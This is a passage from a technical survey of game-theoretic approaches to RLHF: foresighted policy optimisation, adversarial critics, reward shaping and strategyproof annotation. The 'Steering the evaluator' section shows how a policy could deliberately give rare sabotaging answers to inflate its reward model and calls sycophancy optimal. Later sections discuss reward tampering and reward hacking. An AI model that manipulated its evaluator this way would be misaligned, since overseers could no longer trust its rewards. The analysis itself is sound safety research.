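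Gauthier and colleagues found much the same in a simulation with ten-dimensional outputs. Standard training stayed far from the target when the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units, but widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the failure. With the smaller reward model, raising the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping the whole history brought the policy close to the target.

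### Foresighted policy optimisation

Adding the steering term to standard training gives what Gauthier and colleagues call foresighted policy optimisation, or FPO. The exact term needs the inverse of an enormous matrix, so they approximate it twice. They treat the matrix ∂²L/∂φ² as the identity, and they replace the average gradient g with the gradient of the response's own score. With a squared-error loss the correction becomes

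−(r(y) − U(y)) |∇r(y)|²,

which penalises responses that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. This "relaxed" version requires the true utility, or the true preferences when the data are pairwise. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the score was probably too high.

In the ten-dimensional simulation, the relaxed version converged to the target, but standard training did not. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. This assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues examined, but replacing the true matrix with the identity still barely changed the direction of the correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

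The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and ran on a laptop. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight candidate responses to a prompt, the method selected one, and both models trained on it. The three resulting policies then answered all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and Qwen3.5-9B judged the answers in pairs.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
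|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first row is not a like-for-like comparison, because relaxed FPO uses the source of the true preferences when it selects a response and standard training does not. That source was a frozen copy of the initial model, which scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. Relaxed FPO therefore favours responses that the initial model was likely to write, much as a KL penalty would. None of the comparisons includes the initial model, so standard training may have made the policy worse, or relaxed FPO may simply have changed it less.

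Relaxed FPO also seems to decline more questions. When asked which Gulf state is "the United what?", it replied that it had no information, while the other two policies named the United Arab Emirates. The judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods, so declining is a fairly safe strategy.

The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. It scores 52.5 per cent when ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once. The estimate gave the same direction for the reward model's error as the true preferences did in 93 per cent of cases. Knowing the direction apparently helped much less than knowing the size of the error, or than the other effects of consulting the initial model.

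### Steering the evaluator

The policy leads in this game and maximises the evaluator's score. Because it anticipates how the evaluator will respond, it can raise that score by changing the evaluator. This did no harm in the line example, because the annotators' labels were exactly right and the policy had a single output. Relaxing either assumption changes the result.

Suppose first that annotators overrate assertive answers, inflating their labels by 2y. The refitted slope is now 5 − y, and the policy with foresight chooses y = 2. Its score rises to 6, while the true utility falls from 2.16 to 2.00. Without foresight, mutual best responses under the same labels give y = 3.33 and a true utility of −1.11. Foresight limits the damage here but cannot reveal that the labels are wrong.

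If the labels are honest again but the policy can vary its answers, it can give y = 1.2 in 99 per cent of cases and y = −10, a uselessly evasive answer with a true utility of −130, in the other 1 per cent. The terrible answers raise the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin from 1.8 to about 6.4. The usual answer then scores 7.7, although its true utility is still 2.16. The policy's average payoff after costs rises from 1.8 to 6.4, while the average true utility falls from 2.16 to 0.84. A leader therefore does best by occasionally sabotaging the data, even though every label is accurate. A short-sighted policy would not do this, because it treats the slope as fixed, and at a fixed slope the evasive answer only lowers its score.

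Gauthier and colleagues describe the optimal policy as naturally self-correcting, but they acknowledge that their formula also gives a positive bonus to a response that pushes the reward model towards overrating it. They call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the evaluator this way.

The tested version of FPO largely avoids this incentive because of its second approximation. A line fitted at y = 1.2 scores the evasive answer at −18, which is 112 too high. The relaxed correction penalises the answer for that error, whereas the exact steering term gives it a bonus of about 933 because training on it would raise the scores of the policy's usual answers. So the tested method is better understood as a penalty on overrated responses than as foresight, and its results are weak evidence about what a policy following the exact gradient would do.

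Some researchers recommend short-sightedness as a safeguard for this reason. In 2021 work on reward tampering, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that judge future outcomes by their present reward function and so gain nothing by changing it. The ordinary policy gradient does something similar when it holds the reward model fixed. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA in 2025, which trains an agent to maximise only the immediate reward for each action and relies on an overseer's approval to encourage actions with good long-term prospects. MONA addresses plans within a single task, whereas steering a reward model happens across rounds of training. In both cases, the safeguard is to stop the later benefits of a manipulation from reinforcing it.

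Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this safeguard can fail easily. They consider a recommender that can score well either by predicting users' clicks better or by making its users more predictable. A short-sighted learner does not pursue the second route, but the incentive remains, and a change in the training procedure can expose it. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers, and a deliberately bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict next time. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained several copies and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, the programs often learned to exploit it, although the loss function had not changed.

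Iterative RLHF is open to the same failure, even if no single run has foresight. A developer might run several policies, each with its own reward model, and keep the one with the highest final score. In the line example, the developer would keep the sabotaging policy, which scores 7.0 on average, over the honest one, which scores 2.16. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own manipulation. This worked in the simple tests but not in their simulated recommender.

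The argument against relying on short-sightedness is that a short-sighted policy still changes its evaluator, but without considering the consequences. It ends up at y = 2, or circles through A, C and B. Krueger and colleagues themselves point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues, who studied AI systems that can influence what users want, argued that a shorter horizon only partly reduces unwanted influence. They compared eight definitions of alignment for such systems and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

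Some repairs to a reward model avoid the choice between the two. Keeping old comparisons, adding comparisons that the policy did not help generate, and using a more flexible model all reduce the policy's influence over its evaluator. This improves the short-sighted solution and also reduces what the policy gains by steering. Gauthier and colleagues' simulations support two of these repairs, and it would be sensible to try those before training a policy to anticipate its evaluator.

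### Evaluators that oppose the policy

The steering term is zero when the evaluator minimises the policy's own payoff J, because ∂J/∂φ = 0 at the evaluator's best response. The ordinary gradient is then the same as the leader's gradient. If the game also meets the concave-convex conditions of the minimax theorem, its Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide. Two methods for training language models use roughly this kind of opponent.

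In *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, which may cover some responses poorly. Their method, SPAC, pairs the policy with a critic that chooses a score function f. Write G(f, π) for the average score of the policy's responses minus that of reference responses, and E(f) for how badly f fits the annotators' choices. The policy maximises G(f, π), while the critic minimises G(f, π) + λE(f). The critic therefore chooses scores that favour the policy as little as possible over the reference while still fitting the data reasonably well, so a policy gains little from responses the data don't cover.

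As written, this game is not quite zero-sum, because the penalty λE(f) is in the critic's objective but not the policy's. This doesn't affect the Nash equilibrium, since the policy can't change E(f) while f is fixed, but it does matter when the policy leads. Suppose the policy gives a new response with probability π and a reference response otherwise, f is the new response's score minus the reference response's, and E(f) = (f − 1)²/2, so f = 1 fits the data best. The critic's best reply is f = 1 − π/λ. With λ = 0.5, the three solutions are as follows.

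| Solution | Probability of the new response | Critic's f |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leader whose payoff includes λE(f) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leader whose payoff omits λE(f) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The leader in the last example underuses a good response to keep the critic less pessimistic. SPAC's algorithm avoids this because it never computes how the leader affects the critic. It finds the critic's best reply to the current policy, takes a small step to improve the policy with the critic's scores held fixed, and repeats. The name "Stackelberg" describes the order of the updates, but the algorithm finds the solution of the zero-sum game.

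Ji and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on n comparisons and averaged over T rounds, its shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√T. The data need to cover only the responses the best policy would give. The proof assumes that each response has a true score and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't extend to preference cycles. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SPAC raised the average on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 60.10 to 64.47, compared with 61.95 for DPO. Those benchmarks are a better measure of whether training improved or damaged the model's abilities than of whether people prefer its answers.

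In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), the follower changes the data instead of the scores. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the follower choose the worst distribution of preferences within a Wasserstein distance ε of the observed one. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The policy maximises the average log-probability of the choices in the follower's distribution under the Bradley-Terry model, where the score R(y) is a multiple of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). This is the DPO objective with an adversary added. Pásztor and colleagues distinguish SGPO from SLHF because SGPO's follower is not a second policy, and because SLHF does not assume transitive preferences.

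SGPO is a zero-sum game. Its payoff is linear in the follower's distribution and concave in the policy's log-probabilities (up to a constant for each prompt). If those log-probabilities are free parameters in a closed, bounded and convex set, and the ball of allowed distributions is fixed, the Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy. The payoff may not be concave when the policy is a neural network. The practical algorithm also has the model annotate its own responses and centres the ball on the resulting score gaps, so the set of allowed distributions changes with the policy and the standard minimax theorem no longer applies directly.

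The follower doesn't change which policy is best if it can shift individual score gaps R(y) − R(y′) by any amount within the limit on average distance. It does the most harm by shifting a tiny share of the pairs a very long way, which lowers the payoff by ε for every policy. Any benefit from including the follower must therefore come from further limits on the shifts or from how the algorithm approximates the game.

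SGPO's theoretical advantage over DPO is also doubtful. Chu and colleagues bound SGPO's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the true preferences, by 2Lε when those preferences lie within ε of the data. Here L limits how fast performance can change with the distribution. If L applies to every policy, the same argument gives DPO the same bound. Their comparison divides a lower bound on DPO's regret, for true preferences more than 2ε from the data, by SGPO's upper bound, which holds only within ε.

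The experiments provide better evidence. Chu and colleagues' algorithm starts from 2,000 human comparisons and has the model annotate the rest. It brought Mistral-7B to a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 24.44, compared with 15.39 for an earlier self-annotation method and 9.03 for DPO on the human comparisons alone. With ε = 0, which removes the adversary, it scored 19.76. The adversary therefore added 4.7 points at its best setting, ε = 0.01, and self-annotation accounts for most of the gain over DPO. At ε = 0.1 the score was 19.78, almost the same as without the adversary.

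## When the designer commits first

Garrido-Merchán treats ordinary RLHF as a game in which the developer moves first by fixing the reward model, and the policy then responds to it. In this game, reward hacking is a good response to a badly chosen reward model. Most developers choose a reward model that matches their best estimate of what users want, but a developer who anticipates the policy's response can sometimes serve users better by choosing a different one.

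### Exaggerating the reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the trained policy gives each answer with probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward).

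If the designer uses the true values as rewards, the weights are 0.9e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1e² = 0.74. The policy then gives the neutral answer 23 per cent of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the designer commits to rewards of 0 and 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1e³ = 2.01. The policy then gives the neutral answer 69 per cent of the time, and the user's average utility rises to 1.69.

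Only the difference between the rewards matters, because adding a constant to both multiplies both weights by the same factor. Rewards of 0 and 3 triple the true difference, which has the same effect as keeping the true values and cutting the penalty to a third. The policy's KL divergence from the base model also rises from 0.07 to 1.00.

The designer gains only because its payoff leaves out that divergence. If its payoff included the model's penalty, honest rewards would give it 1.23 − 0.07 = 1.16 and exaggerated rewards 1.69 − 1.00 = 0.69. When the two payoffs are identical, no commitment can beat the true values, because with them the model already maximises the designer's payoff. A designer who thinks the penalty reflects real harm, such as less fluent text, should therefore include it. Wang and colleagues instead restrict every reward to a range from 0 to B.

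### The best bounded reward

Let u(y) be the user's value for response y, and let U = Σ π(y) u(y) be the average under the trained policy π. Differentiating the formula for π gives

∂U/∂r(y) = π(y) (u(y) − U) / β,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Raising a response's reward helps if the response is better than the policy's current average, and hurts if it is worse. At the optimum, then, every response above the average has the maximum reward B and every response below it has 0. This is the threshold theorem that Wang and colleagues prove. The threshold m is the average utility of the policy that results from training on it.

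The definition is circular, but the threshold is easy to compute. Define

F(m) = Σ π₀(y) w(y) (u(y) − m),

where π₀ is the base model and w(y) is exp(B/β) if u(y) is at least m and 1 otherwise. F decreases as m rises and equals zero only at the best threshold, so one can find it by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In the political example with B = 3, the equation is 0.9(1 − m) + 2.01(2 − m) = 0, and the solution is 1.69. A language model has too many responses to sum over, so Wang and colleagues average over a sample from the base model, usually ten responses.

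With two responses, the theorem amounts to rewarding the better one as much as possible. A third response makes the solution less obvious. Suppose the base model gives an excellent answer (worth 3) 1 per cent of the time, a good one (worth 2) 19 per cent of the time and a poor one (worth 0) 80 per cent of the time. Let B = 3 and β = 1.

| Rewards (excellent, good, poor) | Trained policy | Average utility |
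|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 (the true values) | 8%, 58%, 33% | 1.42 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 17%, 16%, 67% | 0.83 |
| 3, 3, 0 (the threshold reward) | 4%, 79%, 17% | 1.71 |

Rewarding only the excellent answer works badly because that answer is so rare that a bounded reward can't make it common. The threshold reward gives the good and excellent answers the same reward, so the policy gives the excellent one less often than it would under the true values. If B rises above about 5.1, the policy's average can exceed 2, in which case the good answer falls below the threshold and loses its reward.

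### Too many Nash equilibria

If the designer and the model instead choose at the same time, any reward paired with the policy that best responds to it is a Nash equilibrium. The designer's payoff, Σ π(y) u(y), does not contain the reward, so for a fixed policy every reward gives the designer the same payoff and is a best response.

In the political example with B = 3, these equilibria include rewards of 3 and 0, which favour the answer the user dislikes and yield a utility of 1.01. They also include the honest rewards, which yield 1.23, and the exaggerated ones, which yield 1.69. The Nash condition does not distinguish between them, but a designer who commits first chooses the best one. The KL penalty rules out ties. The Stackelberg solution here is also a Nash equilibrium, unlike in the two-by-two game, where the leader commits to a mixture that it would abandon in simultaneous play.

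The indeterminacy in the simultaneous game disappears if the designer loses even 0.001 by using any reward other than the true values. Its only best response is then to use the true values, and the only equilibrium yields 1.23. A designer who commits first would accept the 0.001 loss to get 1.69.

### Tests on language models

A hard threshold jumps from 0 to B at a single point, so a small error in the estimated utility can change a response's reward completely. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues replace it with the smooth curve B / (1 + exp(−α(u(y) − m))), where α sets the steepness. They also keep the model's weights fixed and use the reward during generation to change the probabilities of candidate tokens. Existing methods of this kind include ARGS, which scores each candidate token with the reward model, and controlled decoding, which trains a second model to predict the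 reward of the finished response.

The tests used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. Averaged over six settings, the shaped reward won or tied 66.8 per cent of comparisons with the unshaped one. It averaged 69.6 and 66.7 per cent against two simpler ways of rescaling the rewards. Results in individual settings ranged from 59.3 to 76 per cent.

These rates look stronger than they are because ties count as successes. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67 per cent against the other. The average rewards are easier to interpret. Shaping raised them by 0.10 to 0.32 points across all six settings, compared with the 0.15 to 2.11 points that the unshaped methods had gained over the base model. The same reward model guided the writing and scored the results, but the shaped reward still came first in three further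 tests with a different model as scorer, though in one its lead over the unshaped reward was only 0.06.

The experiments give some evidence that shaping does more than weaken the KL penalty, which is all it does in the two-response example. Wang and colleagues chose the reward strength 1/β that worked best for the unshaped method before its outputs deteriorated, and used that strength for every method. On one set of prompts only, they also tried the smooth curve with the average of the sampled rewards as its threshold. This scored 3.30 with ARGS and 3.18 with controlled decoding, compared with 3.40 and 3.37 for the computed threshold, so the position of the threshold seems to matter.

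### Bounds, errors and reward hacking

Without the bound B, the designer in the political example would make the reward difference as large as possible, and the policy would give the neutral answer every time. This is risky because u is itself the output of a reward model and may not be exactly right. Pushing a policy hard towards the answers a reward model scores highest can lead to reward hacking.

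When Wang and colleagues increased the reward strength in ARGS on Qwen3-8B, the average reward rose but the rate of wins and ties against the base model fell below 40 per cent. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this at every strength they tried. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It limits the KL divergence from the base model to TB/β for a response of T tokens. For 128 tokens and B/β = 5, the limit is 640, which is far too large to exclude bad text.

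Exaggeration also increases the harm from a wrong estimate. Suppose the designer has the political example backwards, and the user values the left-leaning answer at 2 and the neutral one at 1. The base model alone would give the user 1.90. Training on the mistaken values lowers this to 1.77, and training on the exaggerated version lowers it to 1.31. Exaggerating therefore loses 0.59 relative to the base model, exactly what it gains when the estimate is right. Random error worries me less, since adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward barely changed the results in two tests. Systematic error worries me more because every sample repeats it, and reward models are probably least reliable on the rare responses that the designer most wants to promote.

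### Earlier methods for the same problem

Other researchers had put the reward designer first before this, for policies without such a convenient formula. Let x be the reward's parameters, θ the policy's parameters, V(x, θ) the policy's payoff and f(x, θ) the designer's. PARL, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes

df/dx = ∂f/∂x − (∂f/∂θ)(∂²V/∂θ²)⁻¹(∂²V/∂θ∂x).

This gradient has the same form as the gradient of a policy that leads, with the players swapped. In the reward-design problem, the first term is zero because the designer's payoff does not depend directly on the reward. A designer who ignored the policy's response would therefore have a gradient of zero, which is the same indeterminacy found in the Nash equilibrium.

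The second term needs a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every policy parameter, or 10¹⁸ entries for a policy with a billion of them. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, add that PARL assumes a strongly convex problem for the follower, which reinforcement learning generally does not provide. They replace the requirement that the policy best-responds with a penalty, and maximise

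f(x, θ) − λ [max over θ′ of V(x, θ′) − V(x, θ)]

over x and θ together. The bracket is what the policy loses by not best-responding. Its gradient uses only first derivatives, but each step requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward. A second version of the penalty checks the policy's choices state by state.

The weight λ has to be large, because a small λ lets the designer assume a more favourable policy than training will produce. In the political example, the bracket equals the KL divergence between the policy and its best response. With rewards of 0 and 3, the penalised problem predicts a utility of 1.86 at λ = 1, 1.71 at λ = 10 and 1.69 at λ = 100. To bring the policy's loss below δ, Shen and colleagues need λ to grow as 1/δ, or as 1/√δ with the second penalty, and the number of steps grows with λ.

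### One game, two leaders

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* lets us compare the two orders within one game. The policy controls a simulated robot and is trained to earn a high reward. The reward function learns from ranked pairs of behaviours, mainly pairs that rank an expert's behaviour above the policy's own. It learns to give the worse behaviour in each pair a score of 0 and the better one a fixed positive score.

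When the reward function leads, it must fit the rankings of every earlier policy as well as the current one, so it changes more gradually than when it follows. Neither algorithm computes how the follower's response changes with the leader's parameters. They implement the order of play only through how long each player trains and which data the reward function is fitted to.

Both versions learned from one recording of the expert that omitted the expert's actions. After two million steps on five robots, the version with the policy leading averaged 94 per cent of the expert's performance, and the version with the reward leading averaged 96 per cent. The difference is negligible given the variation between runs.

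The order mattered more when the task changed during training. In one test with a hopping robot, the expert began to hop backwards, and the version with the policy leading adapted faster because the version with the reward leading had to unlearn rankings from the robot's past. In a second test, the robot became 20 per cent heavier, and the version with the reward leading adapted faster because its reward function already covered a wide range of behaviour. These results may owe more to the stored data than to leadership, since a reward function that follows could also keep old rankings. Keeping every old comparison helped in Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, but these results suggest that it would make the reward model adapt more slowly if annotators' preferences changed.

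### Annotators who know the rule

The designer also commits to a rule for combining annotators' labels, and the annotators are the followers. An annotator who cares how the model turns out may get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces one such incentive to the Borda ranking implicit in RLHF. The running example, in which 40, 35 and 25 per cent of annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, shows that NLHF and SLHF also create an incentive to misreport.

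| Method | Honest result | Misreport | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, even sampling | B | 10% switch from A-B-C to A-C-B | A |
| NLHF, no penalty | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 10% switch from A-B-C to B-A-C | A 62.5%, B 25%, C 12.5% |
| SLHF leader, no penalty | A | 20% switch from B-C-A to C-B-A | C |

The annotators who misreport get a result they prefer in every row. In the NLHF case, they make A more common by ranking it lower. Manipulation can also backfire. Under RLHF, A wins if between 5 and 20 per cent of annotators make the switch, but if more than 20 per cent do, the winner is C, which they like least.

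Paid annotators may not care enough to misreport, or know enough about the rule to do it well. But there is some evidence that people respond to such incentives. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) cites a 2015 study that found people misreported more under ordinary least squares than under a rule where misreporting could not help them.

### What strategyproofness costs

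A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features of a response. In one of its examples, the first annotator values only feature 1 and the second only feature 2. Response a has 0.5 units of each feature, and response b has 0.75 units of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both annotators report truthfully, a rule that maximises total reported reward chooses a, for a total of 1. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the rule chooses b. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

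Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic annotator can reduce average welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

Making the rule strategyproof also limits the welfare it can guarantee. They prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed alternatives. For example, suppose ten annotators each have a favourite response worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following one annotator, even one picked at random, gives an average of 0.1, while the compromise gives 0.99.

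That is a worst case, and the result improves under further assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's weights separately and taking the median weight for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. An annotator who is already above the median cannot move it by exaggerating. The method also requires that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. If the estimates are also perfect, the annotators in effect decide by majority vote whether the policy should have more or less of each feature, and nobody gains by lying in a vote between two options. The features of real responses can seldom be set independently. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

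With k annotators, d features and n comparisons from each annotator, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly as √(d/n), and the shortfall in welfare shrinks roughly as √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Both rates also depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Constants and coverage aside, with 100 annotators and 10 features, the second term in the welfare rate stays above 1 until each annotator has made 100,000 comparisons. The first term relies on the median being close to the average, which it won't be if a minority cares much more than everyone else.

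In the simpler problem of fitting a line to numbers that people report, the accuracy lost to strategyproofness depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of people. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* gives a deterministic strategyproof rule whose error is at most d + 1 times the best possible, and proves that no such rule can guarantee a smaller multiple.

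Payments can avoid the conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several schemes, including versions of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the harm their report does to the others. In the example with responses a and b, the first annotator would pay nothing if the rule chose a. Lying to get b would lower the second annotator's payoff by 0.5, so the first would pay 0.5 and keep 0.25, less than the 0.5 from honesty. These schemes are difficult to use in practice because developers pay annotators and rarely fine them, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives unrealistic in many applications.

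### Noisy labels and exaggeration

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that the incentive to lie can depend on how noisy the labels are. In their setup, annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the trained model answers each question by choosing between two options according to its fitted probabilities. An annotator who mildly prefers one option might honestly pick it 73 per cent of the time. Picking it every time moves the trained model further in their favour, so the annotator always benefits from exaggerating.

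In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, RLHF is strategyproof if honest annotators already pick their preferred option every time, because they have nothing left to exaggerate. The policy keeps its fitted probabilities, and its overall effect on each person is the same as if it picked a random annotator for each question and followed that annotator's choice. A false label therefore only makes the option that the annotator likes less more likely. Annotators in the running example also always pick their preferred option, but they can still manipulate RLHF because training pushes the policy to the response with the highest score, so lowering B's score can make A win. The usual practice of optimising the policy against the scores thus removes the protection against manipulation.

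A model that follows randomly chosen annotators also ignores how much they care. Suppose one person in ten would gain 10 from an option and the other nine would each lose 1. The option increases total welfare, but the model chooses it only 10 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from such a rule can be arbitrarily large. They found a limited loss in all four sets of human choices they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger.
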